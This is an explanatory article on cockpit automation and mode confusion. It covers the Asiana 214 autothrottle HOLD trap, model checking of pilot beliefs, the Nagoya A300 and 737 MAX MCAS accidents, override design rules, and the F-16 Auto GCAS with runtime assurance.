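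The problem had also surprised an FAA test pilot who had 500 hours on the 777. In 2010 he was flying a Boeing 787, which has essentially the same autothrottle logic, and was alarmed to find that the autothrottle did not maintain speed in HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote that Boeing responded with clearer guidance for the 787 but did nothing for the 777. A simulator instructor, however, recalled learning of the exception from a 2012 update to the 777 manual. Experienced 777 pilots called the problem the "FLCH trap", according to an article published by Informa Markets.

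### Crew error and a confusing design

Asiana and Boeing disagreed about the cause before the NTSB published its findings. Asiana accepted that its pilots were partly responsible but also blamed the autothrottle logic and called the low-speed warning "inadequate" (AIN, 2014). Boeing replied that the pilots were solely to blame and the autothrottle had worked properly (Los Angeles Times, *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight*, 2014). Boeing's reply did not settle whether the design had contributed, because an autothrottle can work properly and still be hard to understand.

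The NTSB's finding of probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and delayed the go-around. Asiana required its pilots to abandon any approach that was not stable at 500 feet. At that height, Flight 214's engines were idling and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. Cox judged that adding normal approach thrust at that point would have produced a safe landing. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose as the aircraft sank too low, which slowed it further. He recalled thinking that he would fail his training flight if the runway lights turned all red.

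The NTSB listed the automation among the contributing factors because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not adequately explain its complexities, which made a mode error more likely. The other factors were poor communication about mode selections, inadequate training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. For example, the pilot flying did not announce that he had selected FLCH, and the instructor was probably attending to the flaps.

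There is a strong case for blaming the crew, who did not need to understand HOLD to see that the aircraft was too slow. But so many trained people, including instructors and a test pilot, misunderstood HOLD in the same way that their mistakes are also evidence against the design. Better training can correct the misunderstanding, but pilots still have to remember the exception during an approach, when they are busy and tired. The NTSB therefore called for a simpler design as well as better training.

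The NTSB (2014) made 27 recommendations, including 15 to the FAA and two to Boeing. They included a review of how the FAA had certified the 777's automation. AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'* reported that board members did not fully agree on how far the response should go. The NTSB also asked Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often. The airline's policy had been to use as much automation as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

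### Do pilots notice mode changes?

The NTSB was not surprised that the crew had missed the word HOLD. In its report, quoted in *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the agency cited research showing that pilots often miss changes on the mode display, especially unexpected ones.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested this in 2007 by tracking pilots' eyes. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour simulator scenario with planned automation problems. They looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the software made by itself.

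A pilot can also look directly at an indication without becoming aware of what it means. Mumaw and Billman cite the 2007 experiment as evidence of this in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, and add that a person can be aware of information without looking straight at it. Eye tracking can therefore show that a pilot's gaze never reached the word HOLD, but it is weaker evidence of what the pilot knew.

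Johnson and Pritchett (2007), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice a wrong mode from its effect on the flight path. They used the angle and rate descent modes, which Sarter and Woods had found easy to confuse. Airline pilots flew landing approaches in the angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the rate mode, which made the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path. The sample was small, and because the pilots had not selected the rate mode themselves, the result applies best to unexpected mode changes.

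One common remedy is for pilots to read mode changes aloud. Airbus and Boeing recommend it, according to a document from an FAA advisory committee, but research on its benefits has had mixed results. The committee reasoned that a callout helps only if the pilot thinks about the mode instead of reciting it by rote. On flight 214, a callout of "HOLD" might have alerted the instructor, but the pilot flying believed the autothrottle would hold the speed anyway.

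### Searching for mode confusion before flight

Engineers can look for such misunderstandings before an aircraft flies. They describe the automation as a *state machine*, which lists the states the system can be in and the events that move it between them. They describe the pilot's belief about the automation in the same way. In a method called *model checking*, a program then runs the two together through every possible sequence of events, searching for a point where the pilot's belief does not match the automation's actual state.

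A much simplified model of the 777 shows the method. The autopilot is either on or off, and the autothrottle is in SPD, THR or HOLD, which makes six possible states. Four events can occur:

- The pilot selects V/S, and the autothrottle changes to SPD.
- The pilot selects FLCH, and the autothrottle changes to THR.
- The pilot pulls the levers back and lets go. If the autothrottle is in THR, it changes to HOLD. Otherwise its mode stays the same.
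- The pilot disconnects the autopilot.

In this model the automation controls the speed in two situations. Either the autothrottle is in SPD and uses thrust, or the autopilot is on and, outside SPD, uses the nose. As a formula:

*speed controlled = (autothrottle in SPD) or (autopilot on)*

The pilot of flight 214 thought the automation would hold the speed whenever the autothrottle was on, and nothing in this model turns the autothrottle off. His belief machine therefore has a single state, "speed controlled", which no event changes. The program has to check whether the formula is true in every state the automation can reach.

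The search starts with the autopilot on and the autothrottle in SPD. One event can lead to two new states, and the formula is true in both. Two events are enough to make it false. The sequence from flight 214 runs as follows:

| Event | Autopilot | Autothrottle | Is the speed controlled? | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On | SPD | Yes, by thrust | Yes |
| Select FLCH | On | THR | Yes, by the nose | Yes |
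| Disconnect the autopilot | Off | THR | No | Yes |
| Pull the levers to idle | Off | HOLD | No | Yes |

The pilots' belief that the automation was holding the speed was wrong even before HOLD appeared. But the autothrottle was then pushing the levers forward for a climb, so the aircraft was unlikely to become too slow. The mistake became dangerous once the levers were at idle in HOLD.

HOLD passes the check when the autopilot is on. Flight 214 had been in that state a few minutes earlier, descending at about 211 knots while the autopilot controlled the speed. A pilot could therefore see HOLD on many ordinary descents without learning that the mode can leave the speed uncontrolled.

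The same method can test a proposed remedy. Suppose a training course teaches pilots that they must control the speed themselves in HOLD, and that turning off the flight directors restores SPD. The engineers update the belief machine and add the two flight director switches to the model. The search finds a sequence in which only one switch is off. The pilot believes SPD has returned, but the autothrottle is still in HOLD. The course would need to say that both switches must be off at the same time, or the designers would need to change the rule.

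### What formal searches have found

John Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) applies model checking to an event from a NASA simulator study. The crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed. As the simulated airliner neared that altitude, the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." A label on the mode display had gone blank, which was the only sign that a change of climb mode would now cancel the capture.

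Rushby's model of the automation had four vertical modes and a setting for whether capture was armed. He assumed that the pilot thinks capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected height or the pilot disarms it. The program took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that had surprised the crew.

He then tried a repair that Leveson and Palmer had proposed after examining the same problem by hand. The program found a new disagreement, in which a pilot who selected "altitude hold" would disarm capture without expecting to. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects but had not reported this one. Rushby corrected it, and the next search found that pressing the capture button a second time might not cancel the capture. After one more change, the program checked all seven remaining states and found no disagreement. Rushby did not know whether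 his model matched the real autopilot, so his results demonstrate the method without certifying a repair.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann applied formal analysis to the information that pilots receive. According to Rushby, they described in a 2000 paper an autopilot then in use whose displays could leave the pilot unable to predict the result of an action. Even a pilot who reads the display correctly and remembers the rules then has to guess.

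Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, and a light that shows the true setting. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the program found no action with a surprising result. Flight 214 had a comparable indication, the word HOLD, but the crew did not notice it, and the eye-tracking results suggest that other crews might not have either. A display that passes a formal check can still fail in the cockpit if the check depends on pilots always reading it.

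The main objection to the method is that the pilot model is a guess, because nobody can inspect a pilot's beliefs directly and different pilots believe different things. Rushby replied that the method looks for design faults, so engineers only need a plausible belief, which they can take from training material or from specialists in human behaviour. If a reasonable belief leads to a surprise, the design or the training deserves attention even if no particular pilot holds it.

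Flight 214 gives this reply some support. Cox found that neither the 777 training slides nor the simulator demonstration of wakeup covered the HOLD exception. A belief machine built from that material would probably have contained the pilot's mistake. Rushby also suggested checking pilots' beliefs about one aircraft against another, to find what they need to relearn when they change types. Checking A320 beliefs against the 777 might have exposed the pilot's expectation of automatic full power.

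The objection still limits what a clean result means, because the program tests only the beliefs that engineers thought to include. They may miss some, since even Asiana's instructors gave three different answers to one question about the autothrottle. Rushby acknowledged that his models also leave out overloaded attention and the difficulty of recalling the right rule, both of which matter on a rushed approach. He recommended using the method alongside simulator tests with real pilots, which capture human behaviour better but can cover only a small fraction of possible sequences.

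Later researchers have tried to reduce these limits. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search with simulations of how pilots and automation interact over time. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) applies model checking to automation in cars. Byrnes and Sturton found 23 transitions whose outcome the specification left ambiguous, so two manufacturers could follow the specification and build systems that behaved differently. They traced these transitions to three major ambiguities. Another 52 transitions broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed of the system's state. Finding an ambiguous outcome requires no model of the driver, so the objection about guessed beliefs does not apply to that part of their work.

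## Nagoya and the 737 MAX: pilot and software command opposite movements

On Asiana 214, neither the pilots nor the software was controlling the speed. In three other accidents, the pilots and the software commanded opposite pitch movements. These accidents, involving an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, killed 610 people.

In each case the software was moving the *tailplane*, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose by pushing or pulling the control column, which moves the *elevator*, the hinged rear part of the tailplane. Holding the column away from neutral takes constant effort, so the pilot or the software "trims" the aircraft by tilting the whole tailplane until no force is needed. The A300's whole tailplane, including the elevator, has about three times the area of the elevator alone. If the two are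 moved in opposition for long enough, the tailplane overpowers the elevator.

### China Airlines 140

China Airlines flight 140, from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya, Japan, on the night of 26 April 1994, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the "go lever", a switch under the thrust lever knob that starts a go-around. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) found that a pilot could do this during normal use of the thrust levers, because gripping the knob moves the fingers in the same direction as operating the switch.

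The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain saw what had happened and told the first officer to "disengage it", which could have meant the go-around mode or the autothrottle. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. Neither announced it, and the Commission could not determine which one had done it. The crew may have wanted to select landing mode and let the autopilots bring the aircraft back to the path. But pressing the landing-mode button did not cancel go-around mode, so the autopilots tried to climb while the first officer pushed the column forward to descend.

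The BEA represented France, where Airbus is based, in the investigation. In comments printed with the report, it argued that the first officer had probably engaged the autopilots without telling the captain. Two seconds later the captain told him to look outside, and then to push the nose down, as if the first officer were still flying by hand.

| Time | Height (feet) | Tailplane, degrees nose-up | Elevator, degrees nose-down | Event |
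|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | 1,070 | 5.3 | 0 to 1 | First officer triggers the go lever |
| 11:14:18 | 1,040 | 5.3 | 3.5 | A pilot engages both autopilots |
| About 11:14:36 | 880 | 12.3 | 8.5 | Tailplane nears its limit |
| 11:14:57 | 570 | 12.3 | 9.9 | Stall protection adds thrust |
| 11:15:03 | 500 | 12.3 | Near its limit | Captain takes over |

The first officer pressed the trim switch on his control wheel at least three times, but the switch did not work while an autopilot was engaged. At about 700 feet he disconnected the autopilots, but the tailplane stayed where it was. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The stall protection then increased the thrust because the angle of attack was too high. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust also pushes the nose up.

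The captain took the controls and pushed the column fully forward, but the nose kept rising. He gave up the landing and selected go-around thrust, which made the climb steeper. The nose pitched up to 52 degrees, and the aircraft stalled at about 1,730 feet and crashed near the runway. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

A push or pull of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the A300's autopilot in every mode except landing and go-around, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*. In those two modes, pushing the column gave the pilot control of the elevator for as long as the push lasted, but the autopilot kept control of the tailplane. The autopilot was programmed to hold the go-around path, so it countered the pilot's push by tilting the tailplane further nose-up.

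In its manual, Airbus explained the partial override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. It also told pilots not to push against an autopilot that was working normally, because of the risk from the tailplane. The Commission thought pilots could find this contradictory, since the manual didn't explain how to tell which situation they were in. It may have added to the confusion that A300 pilots were also allowed to use the column to help the autopilot capture the radio signals for a landing. The captain may also have been relying on his experience with the Boeing 747.

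Unlike the Asiana crew, the captain at Nagoya knew which mode was on, and warned the first officer about it more than once. Neither pilot, however, seems to have known the tailplane's position. The indicators were on the pedestal between the seats, outside the pilots' forward view and hard to read in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally included a sound, the "whooler", to signal tailplane movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever an autopilot was in command.

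### The Interflug incident and other warnings

Crews had got into the same conflict on Airbus aircraft in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and recovered each time. In the most violent of these events, on 11 February 1991, an A310 of the East German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow when a controller told the crew to go around. The autopilot raised the nose further than the pilot wanted, so he pushed against it, and the tailplane moved to 12 degrees nose-up.

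The autopilot then changed to a mode for levelling off, in which force on the column did disconnect it. The pilot was suddenly in sole control of an aircraft badly out of trim. The nose rose to about 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed again four times, while the crew believed the autopilot was still on. They regained control after reducing thrust in a dive and unintentionally trimming the nose down.

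In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that made a 15-kilogram push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended". China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight control computer needed repair, and none needed repair before the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the change would have kept flight 140 from getting so far out of trim. It also said that the French authorities should have pressed Airbus to act sooner and ordered airlines to install the change.

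The BEA objected that the official investigators of the 1989 and 1991 events had found operational causes and had not asked for a change to the autopilot. Pilots learn early in training to disconnect automation they do not understand and to trim away heavy control forces, and the 1989 crew had saved their aircraft by turning the trim wheel by hand. The Commission also held the crew partly responsible, citing the captain's late takeover among other reasons.

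But training had already failed to prevent the mistake. The first officer's records from 1992 show that he completed a simulator exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, although the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish how he had carried out the exercise. In its recommendations, the Commission argued that routine training can only partly prepare crews for emergencies because stress limits their thinking. It asked France and Airbus to review the design with that in mind.

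France made the modification compulsory in August 1994, and the FAA followed in November with a deadline of 60 days. The change did not cover heights below 400 feet, where pushing the control column against a go-around could still move the tailplane the wrong way. The NTSB (1994) had recommended that sufficient force on the controls disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode. By the time the Commission published its report, France was preparing another order to cover the lowest 400 feet.

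### What MCAS did

On the 737 MAX, the conflict arose with the autopilot off. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already high. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by tilting the tailplane to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps fully retracted. Many pilots did not know that MCAS existed, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*.

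The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes how the original version worked:

1. MCAS activated when the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor rose above a threshold.
2. It tilted the tailplane nose-down. The first such movement lasted nine or ten seconds on the accident flights.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel.
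4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS tilted the tailplane again.

If the angle of attack really was too high, lowering the nose would bring the reading down, and MCAS would return the tailplane to its original position. A faulty sensor could keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft did, so the cycle could continue indefinitely.

Each command moved the tailplane by a fixed amount, regardless of its position at the time, as the FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft. Anything the pilot failed to reverse therefore accumulated. Suppose that each command moves the tailplane by *m* and the pilot reverses a fraction *r* of it. After *n* commands:

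*nose-down movement remaining = n × m × (1 − r)*

If a pilot reverses 90 per cent of each software command, the aircraft will be out of trim by one full command after ten commands. If the pilot reverses only half of each, the same error builds up after two.

### One kind of fault on three flights

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor, miscalibrated during an earlier repair, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off, the captain's *stick shaker* began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The two pilots' displays also showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again.

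The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every command but did not fully reverse the last few.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After the software had activated several times, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. He switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

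Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain reversed part of the first MCAS command and all of the second, and the crew then apparently used the cutout switches. But those switches disconnect the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic trim. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, consistent with the switches being on again. Five seconds later MCAS moved the tailplane again, and the nose dropped.

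FlightGlobal reported that Boeing at first defended the design by saying pilots could disable MCAS with the established procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a tailplane that moves without a command from the pilots. The procedure includes using the cutout switches. The previous Lion Air flight is good evidence that a crew could do this, but that crew worked out what to do only after MCAS had activated several times. On flight 302, the switches stopped MCAS but did not remove the nose-down trim.

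Little in the cockpit helped the crews identify the fault. The bad sensor caused both the stall warning and the conflicting speed and height readings, but these pointed to different checklists. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft with the optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS moved the tailplane in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot trimmed. A pilot could easily have thought that the trim switch had solved the problem.

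### The assumption of an immediate response

Manufacturers have to classify each possible failure by the harm it could do, and the classification determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A major failure may reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The rating depended on four assumptions about pilots, as the NTSB reported:

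- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls.
- Countering it would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would take "immediate action" to remove the extra force on the column, for example by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. According to the guidance, pilots would act immediately, so heavy control forces would not last long. Neither the passage the NTSB quotes nor the autopilot rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, gives a response time in seconds.

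Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the tailplane at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. They could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the force on the column. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not also have to deal with a stick shaker and disagreeing displays at the same time, as the accident crews did.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On flight 302, the captain started trimming about 12 seconds after the first movement began and about three seconds after it ended. In the NTSB announcement, Robert Sumwalt, by then the agency's chairman, spoke of "a gap" between the certification assumptions and the crews' experience. The agency worked from preliminary accident reports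 and did not judge the pilots' actions.

A single bad sensor produced all the alerts, so engineers could have predicted them and included them in the simulator test. A manufacturer does have to make some assumptions about pilots and cannot test every combination of failures, but this case did not require an unusual combination.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could produce when their designs rely on pilots responding promptly. It also asked the FAA to find better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that show a crew which action matters most. The Air France 447 investigators had found a similar problem with messages that did not reveal the underlying fault.

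Progress on measuring human responses has been slow. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. Airlinerwatch (2023) reported that a US Department of Transportation review found that the FAA still "lacks quantifiable human factors data". Aviation authorities have also examined the 737 MAX with STPA, a method that looks for hazards in the commands and feedback between controllers.

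### Three override rules

The A300 and the 737 MAX between them show three ways for software to respond when a pilot acts against it.

| Rule | Example | Benefit | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot force disconnects the software | A300 autopilot in most modes | An instinctive push or pull ends the conflict | The pilot may disconnect it by accident, or without noticing, and inherit an aircraft that is out of trim |
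| The software opposes pilot force | A300 autopilot in go-around mode before the modification | A knock on the column does not end a go-around close to the ground | The pilot's effort can hide a growing imbalance |
| Pilot input pauses the software | Original MCAS | The pilot's correction works immediately, and protection returns if the danger persists | With false data, the software repeats the same wrong command |

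Disconnecting when the pilot pushes hard on the column is probably the best rule for an ordinary autopilot, because a pilot who does this usually wants to fly. Choosing how much force to require is difficult. If a light touch is enough, a pilot reaching across the cockpit could disconnect the autopilot by accident, possibly leaving nobody flying. A high threshold makes this less likely, but a deliberate push can then go on for longer before the autopilot disconnects. The Interflug pilots pushed hard enough to disconnect it and still did not realise that they had. Disconnection therefore needs an alert that the crew will notice, and it is safer if the software has not already moved the tailplane far out of trim.

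At Nagoya, the autopilot was carrying out a go-around that the crew did not want, and it used a more powerful control than the one the pilot was holding. Opposing the pilot makes sense when the software is right and the pilot is wrong, so whether software should do so is also a question for systems that take control to prevent a crash.

A pause is useful if the pilot's correction is brief and the software's data are sound. The original MCAS did not detect when a pilot had rejected the same command several times. Stopping it after the second rejection would have been simple, but would also have removed the protection from a pilot who kept trimming towards a real stall. Boeing instead limited what MCAS could do and when it could start again.

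### How the revised MCAS limits itself

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian accident and approved its return in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they disagree, the software deactivates the entire speed trim system, including MCAS, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. The aircraft can fly without that system.

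Releasing the trim switch no longer re-arms MCAS. It can activate once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and it cannot activate again until the angle has returned to a low value. In the formula above, *n* therefore stays at one while the reading remains high. MCAS must also stop moving the tailplane before the pilots lose the elevator movement they need to control pitch, so they can still fly the aircraft with the column if MCAS activates wrongly.

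The flight control computers also check each other for erroneous tailplane commands. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the tailplane system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure, so Boeing no longer has to show that pilots will respond immediately to these failures. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and made the sensor disagreement alert work on every 737 MAX.

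An independent panel found the new design safe in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), but wanted Boeing to give the alert for conflicting airspeeds an appropriate priority so that pilots would know what to deal with first when several alerts came at once. That item remained open when the aircraft returned to service.

A bad sensor can still set off a false stall warning. Regulators in Canada, Europe and the United Arab Emirates wanted an approved way for pilots to silence the stick shaker that gives this warning, such as pulling a circuit breaker, according to Aviation Week. The FAA considered the workload acceptable even with the shaker running, and said reaching the circuit breaker from the pilots' seats would add risk. European regulators also pressed for a third source of angle-of-attack data, probably a calculation from other instruments,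 which could help settle a disagreement between the two sensors. Boeing agreed to add this third source on the 737-10, a later version.

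## Auto GCAS and Guardrails: software that takes control of an F-16 to prevent a crash

In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 fighter during a turn of more than 8 g, or eight times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor called "Two recover" over the radio from another jet. With less than four seconds left before impact, the F-16 rolled upright, pulled into a 5 g climb and levelled off. Shapiro reports in the US Air Force article *Point of Recovery* that the instructor could not tell at first whether the student or the software had flown the recovery. They worked it out after the flight from a recording of the cockpit display.

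The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, it moves the controls without first getting the pilot's approval, so every activation is a forced transition. F-16 pilots dive towards the ground on purpose as part of their work, and the designers had to make the software take control in a way these pilots would tolerate.

### How Auto GCAS chooses its moment

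The software repeats the same loop throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS, along with its altitude, and predicts the path the aircraft would follow through a recovery.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain stored on board.
3. If a crash looks likely, it prompts the pilot to pull up.
4. If the pilot does nothing, it waits until the recovery path only just clears the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g.
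5. When the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

A rough calculation shows how precise the timing must be. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 800 feet per second loses about 570 feet of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 g, less 1 g for gravity, the recovery uses about 2,000 feet at constant speed. A system that allowed three spare seconds would have to act about 1,700 feet higher, where a pilot attacking a ground target might still be diving deliberately.

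Auto GCAS acts when the pilot has no time left to respond, so it fits Bainbridge's recommendation that the fastest failures be handled automatically.

The F-22, a larger stealth fighter, has a simpler version. Its pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the software treats that altitude as the ground. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a June 2020 flight in which a disoriented F-22 pilot had rolled to 135 degrees, well past vertical, with the nose falling. The software took control at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 miles per hour. The recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground.

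### Why pilots accepted it

The designers ranked three requirements, and preventing a crash comes last:

- **Do no harm.** The software must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
- **Do not interfere.** The pilot must be able to fly low, fight, use weapons against ground targets and fly in close formation without setting it off.
- **Prevent collisions.**

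Under this ranking, the software should not take control when the need is uncertain, even though it will then miss some crashes that a system quicker to intervene would have prevented. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites a study in which one pilot thought that a single mistake by the automation would probably lead pilots to do so. If a version that prevents 98 per cent of crashes when it is on annoyed half the pilots into switching it off, it would prevent only 49 per cent overall. A version that prevents 90 per cent, and that everyone leaves on, would prevent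 far more.

Auto GCAS avoids being a nuisance to pilots by acting late. Hobbs and Li explain that it manoeuvres only after the point at which a human pilot would have done so. A competent pilot flying a deliberate dive therefore pulls out before the software activates. If it does activate, the pilot has nearly always missed the moment to act, and so has little reason to resent it.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on whether it avoided nuisance activations, whether training had demonstrated its reliability, and whether its recovery resembled what they would have flown themselves. The system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, which is an obvious response to a dive and therefore easier for a startled pilot to recognise. Test pilots see far more of a system's development than squadron pilots do, so squadron pilots may not trust it for all the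 same reasons.

The system took decades to enter service, partly because it lacked a convincing case. Shapiro writes that it worked by the early 1990s but that the programme then stopped. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor and pilot, found that the original accident analysis lacked the flying hours needed to calculate rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

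By the autumn of 2010 the laboratory that developed Auto GCAS had flown 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. This is a strong result, but it is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about one in 550, and it comes from dives that test crews had planned. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014.

### Override and return of control

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the early test team let them override Auto GCAS at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots later changed that attitude. A possible reason is that a disoriented pilot can be certain the aircraft is level when it is upside down, and will then fight a correct recovery. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says in *Auto GCAS* that the version in service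 still has an override.

A pilot who notices the disorientation in time may not need to wait for the software to step in. Edwards Air Force Base describes a system that engineers tested alongside Auto GCAS in 2010, which lets the pilot start an automatic recovery by hand. The software then takes control at the pilot's request instead of forcing the transition.

The return of control is gentler than the takeover because Auto GCAS gives back an aircraft that is upright and moving away from the ground. Even a dazed pilot then has some time to find out what is happening. The Interflug crew, by contrast, got back an A310 whose tailplane was far out of position. Control can also return gradually. Lockheed Martin describes a student who regained consciousness during the recovery and added his own pull to the software's.

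Shapiro and Lockheed Martin mention neither a check that the pilot is fit to fly nor a signal that the software has returned control. The loop keeps running, so the software could presumably recover the aircraft again if a pilot who was still unconscious let it dive a second time. This would protect against a premature handover, but it would not tell a conscious pilot whether the software still has control.

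### Lives saved, and limits

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest public total. The chief executive of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave these numbers when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as JNS reported in *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Hobbs and Li gave the same numbers in 2023, so the total may be out of date.

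Counting saves requires judging what would have happened otherwise. The Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22s, whereas Lockheed Martin accepted only the one in Alaska, citing an internal Defense Department analysis. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the software never took control. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet over the Gulf of Mexico, and the pilot, who had not realised the aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute, pulled up manually. The Safety Center called this a save because, without the warning, the pilot would probably have gone through the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. That seems reasonable, but it was a save by the alert and provides no evidence about the automatic recovery.

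The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it could prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

Many F-16s do not have Auto GCAS. About two-thirds of the US Air Force's F-16s had it when Popular Science published its article. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, AFRL started with fly-by-wire fighters because it could add the software to their existing flight control computers. Older F-16s with analogue controls needed a different solution. Taiwan was still waiting for a version for its F-16Vs when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. Its defence ministry then wrote to the head of the US Air Force to ask for faster work, and the Americans released new flight software for testing in July, according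 to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

The terrain-based version depends on accurate position data and an accurate map, and because it waits until the last moment to act, it leaves little room for error in either. Hobbs and Li say that hardware and software checks guard against unsafe manoeuvre requests. Auto GCAS does not account for other aircraft, so a separate system, Auto ACAS, handles collisions in the air.

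### Runtime assurance: switching and blending

Engineers call this kind of arrangement *runtime assurance*. A monitor checks a main controller's commands during flight and overrides or alters them when they risk violating a safety limit. In Auto GCAS, the main controller is the pilot. Much of the current interest in runtime assurance comes from the possibility of using a neural network as the main controller instead.

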